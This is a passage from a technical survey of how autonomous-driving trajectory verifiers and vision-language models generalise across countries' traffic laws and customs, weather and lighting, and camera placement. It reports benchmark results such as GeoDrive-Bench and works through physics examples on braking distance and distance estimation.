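The proposed turn is therefore legal in San Francisco and illegal in New York, although a junction without signs can look the same in both. To judge the turn, a verifier would have to know the city, not just the country. In Singapore, a sign shows whether the turn is legal, provided the verifier recognises it. The American rule also requires a complete stop, while one entry for China lists "slow/stop", so a plan that takes the corner at walking pace without stopping may be acceptable in China but not in San Francisco.

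These entries are researchers' summaries, not legal texts. Ma, Xiao and Jiang drew partly on Wikipedia, and they advise developers to check the rules against current official sources. For example, their two entries for India contradict each other. In their list of test situations, left turns on red are forbidden unless a sign allows them, but in their longer handbook, they are generally allowed unless a sign forbids them. A verifier trained on the first entry would reject turns that a verifier trained on the second would accept.

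Developers can unintentionally build one reading of the law into training labels. *VeriDrive* (2026) describes a fixed rule checker that flags any trajectory entering a lane controlled by a red signal. A check like this counts a lawful right turn on red as a violation unless the map data exempt that turn. Small changes to such rules can affect many labels. In *Commit2Drive* (2026), which uses simulated driving, adding a stop-sign rule and a rule on how far a red light's authority reaches changed the set of permitted decisions in 3.4% of the labelled training frames.

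### How GeoDrive-Bench tests regional knowledge

GeoDrive-Bench has 5,053 multiple-choice questions about real driving scenes from China, Japan, Singapore, the UK, India and the United States. The model is not given the country's name and has to infer it from signs, number plates and road markings. About 30% of the questions concern perception, 22% the prediction of other road users' behaviour and 23% planning. The remaining 25% are "region" questions about conventions that may not be visible in the scene, such as the shape of the country's school-warning sign.

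Ma, Xiao and Jiang built the test in four steps:

1. They defined 13 kinds of situation in which countries differ in their rules, enforcement or road infrastructure. Examples are turns on red, bus lanes and box junctions.
2. An object detector searched six public datasets for frames with relevant objects, and a large VLM, which did receive the country and its rule, kept the suitable ones.
3. The researchers generated questions with four options each, including options that would be correct in another country.
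4. A VLM then applied a counterfactual filter. It kept the scene and the question fixed but replaced the local rule with the corresponding rule from each of the other five countries. A question survived only if at least one replacement changed the correct answer.

The filter and some basic quality checks reduced about 17,000 candidate questions to 5,873. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then audited all of these, and human reviewers decided the borderline cases. On a 10% sample, Claude had agreed with human experts 91% of the time, so some of the official answers are probably still wrong.

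A question is kept if its answer changes in even one country, so the correct option may be the same in five of the six. A model that applies only American driving conventions can therefore answer such a question correctly for most of the six countries.

### Scores with and without the local rule

Ma, Xiao and Jiang tested seven open VLMs. They asked for an immediate answer, step-by-step reasoning, or reasoning with the relevant rule in the prompt. The table gives the percentage accuracy of one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. "No rule" means an immediate answer.

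| Country | Perception, no rule | Perception, with rule | Planning, no rule | Planning, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 97.0 | 90.4 | 67.0 | 79.8 |
| India | 90.2 | 93.2 | 76.2 | 53.6 |
| UK | 85.0 | 83.4 | 65.8 | 66.3 |
| Singapore | 79.0 | 75.8 | 75.5 | 71.8 |
| China | 74.7 | 64.7 | 75.2 | 79.9 |
| Japan | 16.4 | 82.4 | 77.5 | 81.8 |

The model scored 16.4% on Japanese perception questions, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, so it chose wrong answers systematically. Ma, Xiao and Jiang give the example of the Japanese stop sign, a downward-pointing red triangle, which means "give way" in many other countries. Models often detect the sign but do not connect it with the duty to stop. Adding the rule to the prompt raised accuracy to 82.4%, while step-by-step reasoning without the rule reached only 18.6%.

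The Japanese gap does not extend to planning. When given no rule, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 77.5% of the Japanese planning questions correctly, its best planning result for any country. One likely reason is that cautious answers such as slowing down or yielding are often right. Another model, InternVL3-8B, answered 61.0% of all the questions correctly with an image and 48.5% without one. A model can therefore misread a country's signs and still do well on planning questions, so the test is a weak guide to how a verifier would score trajectories there.

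Giving a model the correct traffic rule does not always help. Doing so lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's perception score in four of the six countries and cut its planning score in India from 76.2% to 53.6%.

The questions also differ by country. Japanese questions are mostly about road signs, while Indian ones are mostly about pedestrians and overtaking. Each country's scenes come from a single dataset, so the camera and type of road change along with the country. The scores therefore cannot show whether errors on Japanese questions come from ignorance of Japanese law or from difficulty with the dataset's images, although the large gain from adding the rule suggests that images are not the main problem.

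### The effect of a wrong rule

Ma, Xiao and Jiang replaced the correct rule with an unrelated one to test whether models check a rule against the scene. The table shows accuracy for InternVL3-8B. The per-task figures when no rule was given are weighted averages of the published country results, and the overall figure for the unrelated rule is a weighted average of the four tasks.

| Task | No rule, immediate answer | No rule, step by step | Correct rule | Wrong rule |
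|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 62.6 | 58.4 | 88.3 | 62.7 |
| Prediction | 69.6 | 63.2 | 75.8 | 59.8 |
| Planning | 76.2 | 67.1 | 81.2 | 65.2 |
| Region | 37.5 | 42.0 | 61.2 | 39.8 |
| All questions | 61.0 | 57.4 | 77.2 | 57.0 |

Accuracy was 77.2% with the correct rule, 57.0% with the wrong rule and 57.4% with no rule. All three prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning. Ma, Xiao and Jiang conclude that models treat a supplied rule as authoritative without checking that it fits. The no-rule result supports a milder reading for this model, in which the wrong rule mainly removed the benefit of the correct one and added few errors.

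However, the wrong rule always came from another part of the same country's handbook. A model can easily ignore a rule about number plates when the question concerns a stop sign. A verifier in San Francisco that received New York's rule on red lights would reach the wrong verdict using a rule that seems to fit the scene. The experiment did not cover this case, which is the more likely of the two near a border or after a software error.

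Supplying an entire handbook tests whether a model can find the right rule. On planning, InternVL3-8B did about as well with the handbook (82.7%) as with the single rule (81.2%), but Qwen3-VL-8B dropped from 83.3% with the single rule to 51.5% with the handbook. Whether a verifier can work from a full legal text therefore depends heavily on the model.

The researchers also sorted about 500 wrong answers by hand, from InternVL3-8B and a version they had trained on regional rules. For the original model, they attributed 84% of the sampled Japanese errors and 77% of the Indian ones to gaps in rule knowledge. The other categories were misread images, misidentified countries and faulty reasoning. In one set of examples, the model recognised the UK, India and China from their streets and vehicles, but chose the same yellow diamond as the school-warning sign for all three.

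### Training the rules into a model

DriveOPD, the training method that Ma, Xiao and Jiang propose, aims to make the handbook unnecessary while driving. It uses two copies of the same VLM. The teacher receives the image, the question and the country's handbook, in which "this country" replaces every country name. The student receives only the image and the question. The student writes an answer, and training then changes its probabilities for each successive word to bring them closer to the teacher's. For an image x, a question q and a handbook r, the quantity to minimise is

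KL( π(· | x, q, r) ‖ π(· | x, q) )

where π is the model's probability distribution over the next word, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's. It is zero when the student answers exactly as if it had the handbook. The teacher stays fixed throughout, and the correct answers play no part in training.

The method raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's overall accuracy from 57.9% to 75.7% and InternVL3-8B's from 61.0% to 77.3%, with no rule in the prompt. For the Qwen model, accuracy on Japanese perception questions rose from 16.4% to 97.2%, and the standard deviation between countries fell from 12.0 to 4.5 points. The share of InternVL3-8B's sampled Japanese errors due to rule gaps fell from 84% to 34%.

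These gains are little evidence of transfer, because Ma, Xiao and Jiang trained the models on all 5,053 test questions and held back no country. They argue that this is not leakage in the usual sense, since the student never receives the correct answers, but the student does learn from a teacher that has the rules for exactly those questions. The results show that a VLM can learn the rules of six countries, but they do not test it on a country absent from its training. Even on the training questions, improvement was uneven, and the Qwen model's accuracy on the Japanese region questions rose only from 26.7% to 28.1%.

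### Consequences for verifiers that judge legality

DriveReward-1B learned legality from a larger VLM's judgements, so it could inherit that model's regional errors. If the larger model mistakes a Japanese stop sign for a give-way sign, it will label a plan that passes the sign without stopping as legal, and the verifier will learn to approve such plans. DriveReward-1B also starts from a smaller relative of InternVL3-8B, so its prior knowledge may have similar gaps. More labels from the larger model would not correct these errors.

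Fine-tuning can teach a model traffic law, but the law it learns is specific to the country its training data comes from. In *Passing the Driving Knowledge Test*, Wei, Liu and Ohn-Bar built the DriveQA test from images with 220 American signs and about 26,000 written questions generated from 51 American driver's handbooks. Fine-tuning raised one small VLM's average score on the image questions from 41.8% to 86.6%. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4o scored about 94% on signs but only 51 to 60% on who goes first at a junction. Wei and colleagues call their data US-centric. A verifier trained on this data might become more reliable in the United States but more confidently wrong in a country with different rules, such as Japan.

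Legality is hardest to judge when rules conflict. *DriveCombo* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 VLMs on simulated scenes based on traffic codes from five countries. Some scenes involve one rule and others several, and at the hardest level one rule requires an action that another forbids. The models' accuracy fell with more rules and was lowest when rules conflicted, while human drivers scored above 98% on a sample from each level. A verifier that applies each local rule correctly on its own may therefore still misjudge a plan that has to break one rule to obey another.

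A car usually knows where it is, so it could look up the rules instead of inferring the country. Li, Wang and colleagues tried this in 2024 with LLaDA, which works in three steps:

1. GPT-4 receives the location, the current plan and a description of any unexpected event, and picks one or two keywords.
2. A search finds the paragraphs in the local driver's handbook that contain them.
3. GPT-4 revises the plan using those paragraphs.

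The researchers fine-tuned a planner on nuScenes recordings from Singapore and tested it in Boston. With LLaDA's guidance, the average displacement error fell from 0.63 to 0.62 metres and the collision rate from 0.58% to 0.56%, differences too small to show that the rules helped. In a survey, 24 people, three quarters of them from the United States, were shown the relevant law and judged LLaDA's instructions in eight situations. They judged that the instructions strictly followed the law in about 70% of their answers.

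One of LLaDA's own examples shows how a lookup can fail. When an emergency vehicle approaches from behind on a German motorway, the system's advice is to move right. Li, Wang and colleagues describe this as the American rule and note that it is not standard in Germany.

Another approach separates the facts of the scene from the law. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (2026) describes a system that uses a VLM to extract facts about the scene and logical rules to evaluate the likely consequences of each proposed action. Training a planner with this feedback raised its pass rate on the encoded rules from 92.9% to 97.6%, though how much a high pass rate means depends on the quality of those rules. In principle, developers could replace the rules at a border without retraining the VLM, and could test them against the legal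 text.

The Japanese stop sign shows a weakness in this division of labour. If the VLM misclassifies it as a give-way sign, the verdict will be wrong even if the Japanese rules are correct. The largest gap in GeoDrive-Bench is in perception, which this design leaves to the VLM. Developers would have to check both the rule set and the recognition of local signs in each new country.

### Where custom departs from law

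According to GeoDrive-Bench's list of situations, pedestrians have priority at crossings without traffic lights in all six countries it covers. The list describes compliance as high in Japan, mixed in China and weak in India, where the expected behavior is to "slow and assert" despite the law. It gives no measurements of how often drivers yield.

If the descriptions are accurate, what a verifier learns in India depends on the source of its labels. A verifier trained on labels from recorded driving, like those of Sample-and-Verify, would favor plans that continue through the crossing. One trained on labels from the traffic code would favor stopping and would mark many recorded human paths as illegal. Both would judge the scene correctly by their own standards, so the developer has to choose which standard to use.

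The danger also depends on the direction of transfer. A verifier trained on Japanese driving might make a car in India wait much longer than other drivers expect, while one trained on Indian driving might approve a plan in Japan that sends the car toward a pedestrian who is relying on it to stop.

The closest thing to a measured comparison of the gaps that drivers accept comes from the drone recordings made in Germany and San Francisco. nuPlan's standard thresholds marked many safe human manoeuvres in these recordings as violations. The human score under those thresholds combines both countries, so it does not show how far German custom differs from American custom.

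Overtaking depends on both law and custom. Under GeoDrive-Bench's handbook for Japan, drivers may not overtake within 30 metres before a pedestrian crossing. A car at 40 km/h covers that distance in 2.7 seconds, so a single candidate trajectory can contain the whole offence. A verifier that checks only for collisions and road edges would approve that trajectory if nobody was in the way. The handbook for India allows overtaking on the left only in limited cases, such as on some roads with several marked lanes. The handbooks do not show how often drivers in either country follow these rules.

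Current verifiers cannot judge horn use, because a candidate trajectory does not record whether the car sounds its horn. Japan and India both have signs that require drivers to sound the horn in certain places. Sample-and-Verify, DriveVer and DriveReward-1B also receive no sound, so they cannot use another driver's horn as a warning. LLaDA could use honking only because someone described it in words, as in its example of a driver in the left lane of a German motorway who keeps getting honked at from behind.

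### Whose preferences the labels encode

Some developers try to capture good judgement directly by asking people which trajectory is better. Song, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *DriveCritic* because EPDMS, NAVSIM's extended rule-based score, penalises sensible human driving. Human drivers on NAVSIM's test scenes get nearly full marks for avoiding collisions but average only 0.87 each for lane keeping and progress. The lane-keeping score drops to zero if the car stays more than half a metre from the lane's centre for over two seconds, which can happen when a driver edges round a stopped vehicle.

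Song and colleagues collected 5,730 pairs of trajectories in which EPDMS was likely to disagree with human judgement. Each pair consists of the recorded driver's path and an alternative from a fixed list. In some pairs, one path keeps to the lane better and the other makes more progress, while in the rest the paths differ only in progress. They then trained a VLM to pick the better path from camera images, an overhead map, the car's motion and the two EPDMS scores in question.

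The paper's main author labelled all 1,166 test pairs alone. For the training pairs that trade lane keeping against progress, the researchers assumed that the recorded driver's path was better. GPT-5 labelled the other training pairs, following instructions based on the author's guidelines. It had matched the author's choices on 82% of comparable test pairs.

DriveCritic agreed with the author on 76.0% of the test pairs, compared with 41.4% for EPDMS and 55.2% for GPT-5 without those instructions. EPDMS scored low partly because the researchers selected pairs on which it was likely to fail. The author preferred the recorded driver's path in 912 of the 1,166 pairs, or 78.2%. Always choosing that path would therefore have matched the labels slightly more often than DriveCritic did, but a car on the road has no such recording. DriveCritic's verdict changed in 18% of pairs when the researchers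 swapped the order of the two paths.

The labels thus mostly reflect the habits of the trained drivers who recorded the data in NAVSIM's four cities, as approved by one researcher. Song and colleagues did not measure agreement between annotators, and they name label bias as a limitation. A driver in Mumbai or Munich might prefer the other path in many of the pairs that differ only in progress. Even the researcher chose the recorded driver's path in just 60% of those pairs.

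Waymo's rater scores also depend on place. Raters deduct points for illegal manoeuvres, which depend on the traffic code, and for needless braking, which depends on a shared idea of when braking is needed. If drivers from several countries rated the same trajectories, developers could measure how much their preferences differ by country. They could then keep the deductions that everyone agrees on and set the others for each country.

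## Weather, light and season

Bad weather can make a verifier's score wrong by reducing what the sensors detect, reducing tyre grip, or changing how other road users behave. Weaker sensing changes only the distribution of the verifier's inputs, p(x), but changes in grip and behaviour can change the correct verdict. With the same plan, a car that stops safely behind a lorry on a dry road may hit it on ice.

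Almost all the evidence concerns sensors, and most of it comes from studies of planners. Two of the studies below include a model that scores a fixed list of trajectories, which is close to what a verifier does.

### What the sensors lose

| Condition | Camera | Lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | Drops on the lens blur parts of the image, and wet roads reflect lights | Weaker reflections, so distant points disappear |
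| Snow | Flakes hide objects, and lying snow covers lane markings | Flakes reflect the laser and appear as false points near the car |
| Fog | Contrast fades with distance | Distant points disappear, and droplets add false points nearby |
| Glare | Bright areas lose all detail | Strong sunlight adds noise and false points |
| Darkness | Noisier and often blurred images | Little effect, because a lidar supplies its own light |

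Radar is much less sensitive to all five, but it can't detect lane markings or the colour of a traffic light, so a verifier that relied on radar alone could not determine whether a plan is legal.

Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, approximate a lidar's losses in fog, rain and snow with a simple formula. The probability that a point at distance d survives is

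P(d) = e^(−αd)

where α grows with the severity of the weather. If α is 0.02 per metre, an invented value, the lidar keeps 67% of points at 20 metres but only 14% at 100 metres. A verifier would still have a good picture of the car in front while a stopped lorry further on had nearly vanished.

*Radar2Plan* (Yao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how such losses affect planning in real weather. The recordings came from DSERT-RoLL, which covers urban and suburban driving in clear weather, fog, rain and snow, and MAN TruckScenes, which covers trucks, mostly on and around motorways. The researchers trained four planners with every combination of camera, lidar and 4D radar, which measures height and relative speed as well as distance and direction. One planner scores 64 fixed trajectories and picks the best. The table gives that planner's average displacement error over six seconds, in metres.

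| Sensors | DSERT-RoLL | MAN TruckScenes |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 3.20 | 5.75 |
| Lidar | 2.81 | 11.81 |
| Radar | 2.71 | 2.11 |
| Camera and lidar | 3.06 | 5.70 |
| Camera and radar | 3.04 | 2.25 |
| Lidar and radar | 2.53 | 2.17 |
| All three | 3.37 | 2.44 |

On DSERT-RoLL, the radar-only versions of the four planners beat the camera-only versions by 0.16 to 0.56 metres on average across all weather, but by 6.35 to 15.72 metres in heavy snow. An overall average can therefore almost completely hide a failure in one kind of weather.

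The trajectory scorer did worst on DSERT-RoLL when it had all three sensors, possibly because it combined them poorly. But each result comes from a single training run, so differences of a few tenths of a metre may be due to chance.

On the truck recordings, radar beat the camera in every condition, including clear weather, so weather alone does not explain radar's advantage. Yao and colleagues shrank the camera images to 192 × 288 pixels, and sharper images might have narrowed the gap. The training data included bad weather, so the study measures how much bad weather degrades the sensor data rather than how a model performs in weather absent from its training data.

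### How grip changes the correct verdict

The largest braking force that the tyres can produce is about μmg, where μ is the friction coefficient between tyre and road, m is the car's mass and g is 9.81 m/s². To stop, this force has to absorb the car's kinetic energy, ½mv². The mass cancels, and the braking distance is

d = v² / (2μg)

As an illustration, suppose μ is 0.7 on a good surface and 0.3 on a slippery one. A car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) needs about 16 metres to stop on the good surface and 38 metres on the slippery one, measured from the point where the brakes act. If a lorry is standing 25 metres beyond that point, a car that plans to brake as hard as the good surface allows will stop about 9 metres short of it. With the same plan on the slippery surface, the car will hit the lorry at about 32 km/h.

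Grip also limits speed in bends, to √(μgr) for a bend of radius r. For a radius of 30 metres, that is about 52 km/h at μ = 0.7 and 34 km/h at μ = 0.3. A car that follows a plan to take this bend at 45 km/h will therefore leave the road at μ = 0.3, although the same plan is possible at μ = 0.7.

NAVSIM's evaluator can't distinguish these cases. According to *NAVSIM*, a controller works out the steering and acceleration needed to follow the plan, and a kinematic bicycle model then moves the car. This model reduces the car to one front and one rear wheel and calculates its path from geometry. Farama's *Kinematics*, the documentation of another driving simulator, gives the equations for speed v and heading ψ as

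dv/dt = a and dψ/dt = (v / l) × sin β

Here a is the commanded acceleration, l is a length that depends on the vehicle, and β depends only on the steering angle. The model has no friction term, so if the controller commands braking at 7 m/s², the simulated car slows at 7 m/s² whether the road is dry or icy. Li, Liu and colleagues do not mention a friction limit in their detailed account of the evaluator, and Karnchanachari and colleagues describe the same type of model for nuPlan.

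The comfort part of PDMS penalises hard braking, but it uses the same limits in all weather and has little weight in the total score. Li, Liu and colleagues add that a known fault gives almost every trajectory full marks for comfort. The emergency stop behind the lorry would therefore score highly on ice as well.

These scores don't reflect grip, so a verifier trained on them, such as DriveVer, can't learn from them that snow affects braking, even when the snow is clearly visible in the image. DriveReferee has the same gap because its fixed rule uses the same vehicle model. Labels from human driving could help, since people slow down on snow, but only if the recordings include such conditions, and nuPlan's developers left out heavy rain.

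A simple check could add the missing signal to a rule-based evaluator. A plan is physically possible only if

a_long² + a_lat² ≤ (μg)²

where a_long is the acceleration along the path and a_lat is the acceleration across it. Braking at 4 m/s² in a straight line passes at μ = 0.7, where the limit is 6.9 m/s², and fails at μ = 0.3, where it is 2.9. The difficulty is that the car has to estimate μ before it brakes. Black ice can look like a damp road, so a camera-based verifier might have no way of telling them apart.

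### How other road users adapt

Drivers may brake earlier and leave longer gaps on a wet road, and pedestrians may hurry across with their hoods up. When snow hides the lanes, cars often follow the tracks of earlier vehicles, which a verifier trained on EPDMS could penalise as poor lane keeping.

These examples are plausible but unmeasured, since none of the weather studies described here isolates changes in how other people drive or walk. NAVSIM would not show such changes either, because its other road users repeat their recorded movements.

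### Scene, season, weather and time of day

Weather rarely changes alone. Winter also brings shorter days, and a test set of rainy drives may come from a different city. Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, tried to separate these influences. They described each driving environment by five factors:

- scene (countryside or city)
- season
- weather (dry, rain or snow)
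- time of day (day or night)
- other road users (cars or animals)

The models, none of which is a verifier, learned to steer and accelerate from camera images. Training usually covered a single combination of factors, and the tests changed one, two or three of them. The tests ran closed-loop in VISTA, a simulator that builds its scenes from recorded drives. Each model drove 100 episodes per condition, and an episode counted as a success if the car lasted 200 steps (just under seven seconds) without a failure such as leaving the road.

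The table shows the average drop in success relative to familiar conditions.

| Change | Drop (%) |
|---|---|
| Countryside to city | 31.2 |
| Day to night | 31.0 |
| Summer to spring | 15.2 |
| Cars to animals | 10.3 |
| Summer to autumn | 9.6 |
| Dry to rain | 6.9 |
| Night to day | 67.4 |
| Autumn to spring | 84.6 |
| Countryside to city, day to night | 28.6 |
| Autumn to summer, day to night | 68.8 |
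| Spring to summer, day to night | 81.0 |
| Countryside to city, dry to rain, cars to animals | 22.3 |
| Summer to winter, dry to snow, cars to animals | 24.5 |
| Countryside to city, spring to summer, day to night | 72.9 |
| Spring to summer, day to night, cars to animals | 82.6 |

Moving to the city and driving at night each reduce performance by about 31%, but together they reduce it less than either does alone. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting may help at night.

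Another possible reason is that each condition is represented by particular recordings, which may differ in other ways. The best model succeeded in 60.6% of episodes in the city on a dry summer day, 84.8% in the city at night and 80.7% in the city in rain. It seems unlikely that darkness and rain both make city driving easier. The daytime recordings may contain harder streets, in which case some of the drops reflect differences between roads as well as the named factor.

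The largest drops all occur in models trained on spring, autumn or night data. The spring models that the study describes were trained on five recordings and the autumn models on one, while the main summer models had fourteen. A shortage of training data could therefore explain part of the apparent effect of season.

### Which models and training data held up

Mallak and Maalouf compared three basic designs: a fully connected network, a convolutional network (CNN) and a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. They also gave transformers the output of DINO, CLIP and BLIP-2, which are large image networks pretrained on general data. These networks stayed frozen while the driving model learned. The table gives success rates in per cent.

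| Model | One change | Two changes | Three changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 40.9 | 40.7 | 39.2 | 40.4 |
| Transformer | 63.3 | 56.3 | 49.4 | 57.2 |
| Transformer with 16 frames | 60.5 | 46.3 | 36.9 | 49.2 |
| CNN with memory, 16 frames | 54.0 | 45.3 | 39.4 | 47.0 |
| DINO and transformer | 86.2 | 81.9 | 85.3 | 84.0 |
| CLIP and transformer | 86.9 | 84.8 | 89.2 | 86.4 |
| BLIP-2 and transformer | 89.0 | 87.6 | 89.8 | 88.5 |

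The fully connected network averaged 36.9%. The frozen image networks brought by far the largest improvement, but BLIP-2 takes about 2.4 seconds per decision, far too slow for a moving car, while DINO takes about 40 milliseconds.

Mallak and Maalouf describe the models with 16 frames as more resilient to the first change. However, the success rate of these models fell little because it was already low. Under familiar conditions, they succeeded in only about 60% of episodes, while the basic CNN and transformer succeeded in 100%.

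The study also compared training conditions, using the same transformer and five recordings each time. Training on dry summer days gave the best average in unfamiliar conditions, at 52.4%, followed by snowy winter days at 50.9% and dry spring days at 45.4%. The winter model reached 98% when only one factor differed from its training conditions, and the authors recommend winter training where such changes are likely. That figure may rest on a single test condition, because only one of those listed for the best model is a single factor away from a snowy winter day in the countryside, and it differs only in having animals instead of cars.

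Using fourteen recordings instead of five gives a gain of 4.8 points, from 52.4% to 57.2%, when both sets come from summer. The study's headline gain of 11.8 points is larger because it compares five spring recordings with fourteen summer ones.

More varied training data improved the BLIP-2 model's success in some places. After the researchers added night drives in the countryside, its success rose from 60.6% to 70.1% in the city by day but fell from 100% to 98.3% in familiar conditions. The night drives did not help in the rainy city, but adding daytime city drives as well raised success there from 78.7% to 93.1%.

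### A trajectory scorer under restyled images

In *The Constant Eye*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) avoided comparing different streets by changing only the images. They used an image generator to redraw each of 2,304 NAVSIM test scenes in ten styles. Some styles imitate weather or light, such as heavy rain, heavy snow and dusk, while others imitate unrelated looks, such as an old photograph or a toy-like version of CARLA. The roads, vehicles and recorded human path stayed the same, apart from small errors by the generator.

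The researchers used about 1,380 of the scenes and five of the styles to test LTF, DiffusionDrive and GTRS-Dense, which scores a fixed list of trajectories. The table gives their EPDMS.

| System | Original images | Restyled images | Restyled, after training on the other five styles | Restyled, with frozen DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 84.5 | 76.0 | 81.9 | 84.8 |
| DiffusionDrive | 87.3 | 80.4 | 82.0 | 86.7 |
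| GTRS-Dense | 87.9 | 82.9 | 85.2 | 87.2 |

The GTRS-Dense result is the most direct evidence here of how a change in appearance affects a verifier. GTRS-Dense had the same list of candidates before and after the change, so its 5-point loss came from how it scored them. Its collision score fell from 99.0 to 97.7, and its drivable-area score from 98.1 to 96.4. These drops are small, but each roughly doubles the shortfall from a perfect score.

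Progress fell more, from 81.8 to 75.9. In one example, GTRS-Dense picked a path on which the car hardly moves. The verifiers tested in familiar conditions tended to make cars drive further, but this may not hold when the images change.

The benchmark scores restyled scenes by the standards of the original day, so it counts all lost progress as an error, even though slower driving might be correct on a road actually covered in snow. A verifier that adjusted its scores for snow would do worse in this test than one that ignored the snow. The published scores also average over the five styles, so they do not isolate the effect of rain or snow.

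Replacing the original image network with frozen DINOv3, a self-supervised network with general pretraining, almost eliminated the loss for all three systems. With a smaller DINOv3 network, LTF scored 84.5 on restyled images when Wang and colleagues kept the network frozen, but 79.9 when they trained it along with LTF. Both versions scored 86.4 on the original images, so testing only on those would not have revealed the difference. Mallak and Maalouf's results also suggest that freezing helps. DriveVer uses a frozen image network too, which may make it more robust, but He and colleagues did not test it on altered images.

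### Synthetic and real bad weather

Each way of testing weather leaves something out.

| Test | What it can establish | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated weather | The effect of one condition on a whole drive | The result depends on how realistically the simulator reproduces the condition |
| Corrupted or restyled recordings | The effect of the images alone, on the same street | Grip and traffic remain those of the original day |
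| Recordings of real bad weather | The effect of real sensor losses | Streets and traffic change along with the weather, and the car can't react to its own errors |
| A real car in bad weather | The combined effect on driving | Few runs, which are hard to repeat |

SHIFT, a 2022 dataset of computer-generated driving scenes, was an early attempt to vary rain, fog, time of day and traffic density in a controlled way. Researchers used it mainly to test perception.

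nuScenes-C, a common test with corrupted recordings, applies 27 kinds of corruption to nuScenes, each at five levels. On its snow, rain and fog images, *GraphWorld* (2026) reports average collision rates of 0.17%, 0.16% and 0.17% for its own planner, compared with 0.08% on clean images. For SparseDrive, it reports 0.30%, 0.31% and 0.36%, while *DIVER* (2025) reports 0.17%, 0.35% and 0.32% on the same three corruptions. The two papers' snow figures for SparseDrive differ by almost a factor of two, so collision rates are comparable only within a single paper. *RoCA* found that motion blur did more harm than low light, with a small version of SparseDrive showing displacement errors of 0.73 metres under blur and 0.58 metres in low light. It also found that adaptation improved planning under both conditions.

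*World4Drive* (2025) compared its planner with LAW on real night and rain scenes from nuScenes. Its planner's collision rate was 63.7% lower at night and 68.8% lower in rain. The choice of planner therefore matters a great deal in such scenes, but the comparison doesn't measure how much darkness or rain degraded either planner.

Lambertenghi and colleagues tested both synthetic and real disturbances on the same car, a Volkswagen Passat steered by a neural network using camera images. The car drove at 20 km/h along a 450-metre street with parked cars and no lane markings. The researchers first corrupted recorded images and measured how much the steering commands changed, then corrupted the live images while the car was driving.

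Errors on the recordings correlated only moderately with failures on the road (rank correlation 0.56), and none of the five worst corruptions by one measure were among the five worst by the other. Synthetic raindrops changed the steering commands more than twice as much as image compression did, yet the car finished the route with the heaviest raindrops and steered off course with heavy compression. Results also depended on how the corruption imitated the weather. The car finished with the strongest version of one snow effect, but with another, which draws individual snowflakes, it failed at the start at every level except the mildest.

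A separate driving system based on lidar also failed in ways its detection rates did not predict. With a simple imitation of rain, it still detected 91% of the vehicles it had found in clean data, but it failed on the road at all three levels of severity. During the runs, parked vehicles briefly disappeared from the detections. A verifier with the same input could approve a plan while a vehicle is missing.

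The researchers then drove the camera-based system on wet ground, in low sun, and with real raindrops or mud on the windscreen. The original network finished one of twelve runs. It failed all three runs with real raindrops, although it had passed the synthetic raindrop test at the highest level. The real test used a longer route, which may explain part of the difference.

A second version of the network, which had also trained on corrupted images, finished all twelve runs. Synthetic corruption can therefore help with training even where it predicts failures poorly. The researchers did not train a third version on an equal amount of extra clean data, so it is uncertain how much the corruption itself helped. Both versions also trained and drove on the same street.

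Even this test on a real car provides little evidence about grip. At 20 km/h, a car stops in about 2 metres at μ = 0.7 and 5 metres at μ = 0.3, so a slippery road adds only about 3 metres, compared with 22 metres at 54 km/h.

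## Cameras, lidar and vehicle size

A network trained on one vehicle's recordings also learns the position and field of view of that vehicle's cameras. On another vehicle, the same street produces a different image, and the network can misplace the road and everything on it. Vehicle size also matters, because a path that suits a small car may put a bus on the kerb. Most of the experiments concern object detectors and planners, with the main exception being GTRS, which scores lists of trajectories.

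### How a camera image gives distance

On a flat road, with the camera pointing horizontally, an object's distance follows from the point where it touches the road in the image:

distance = focal length × camera height / pixels below the horizon

The focal length, given here in pixels, describes how strongly the lens magnifies. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a camera 1.5 metres above the road, a lorry 30 metres away touches the road 50 pixels below the horizon. If every training image comes from such a camera, 50 pixels always means 30 metres, and the network can learn that link directly without anyone programming the formula.

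With the camera raised to 1.8 metres, the same lorry appears 60 pixels below the horizon. A network that still uses the old height of 1.5 metres calculates its distance as 1,000 × 1.5 / 60 = 25 metres. With the camera lowered to 1.2 metres, the network calculates 37.5 metres.

Small errors in pitch, the camera's tilt up or down, distort the distance estimate more. From a height of 1.5 metres, the line to a point 30 metres away slopes down by only 2.9 degrees. If the camera points one degree lower than assumed, the lorry appears higher in the image and the estimate rises to 1.5 / tan 1.86°, or about 46 metres. If it points one degree higher, the estimate falls to about 22 metres. Hard braking tilts the camera down, and a heavy load in the boot tilts it up.

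Real networks also use other cues, such as an object's apparent size. In *CHARM3R*, Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained the detector GUP Net on images from one camera height in the CARLA simulator, then tested it at other heights. The detector placed objects an average of 0.63 metres too close when the camera was raised 0.76 metres, and 0.53 metres too far away when it was lowered 0.70 metres. These errors are in the directions the formula predicts, but are much smaller than it predicts for distant objects, perhaps partly because errors in opposite directions cancel in an average.

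Raising or lowering the camera sharply reduced GUP Net's accuracy in locating objects. When predicted and true boxes had to overlap by 70%, accuracy fell from 53.8% to 7.2% with the higher camera and 9.5% with the lower one. When the required overlap was 50%, it fell from 76.5% to about 41% in both cases. Replacing the estimated depth with the true depth raised accuracy with the higher camera from 7.2% to 39.0% at the 70% threshold, a larger gain than from correcting any other single coordinate.

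### From a wrong distance to a wrong score

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary lorry 30 metres ahead, and its planner proposes braking at 3 m/s². The car needs 37.5 metres to stop, so it will hit the lorry at about 24 km/h. A verifier whose camera points one degree too low estimates that the lorry is 46 metres away. It therefore calculates that the car will stop with more than 8 metres to spare, and accepts the plan.

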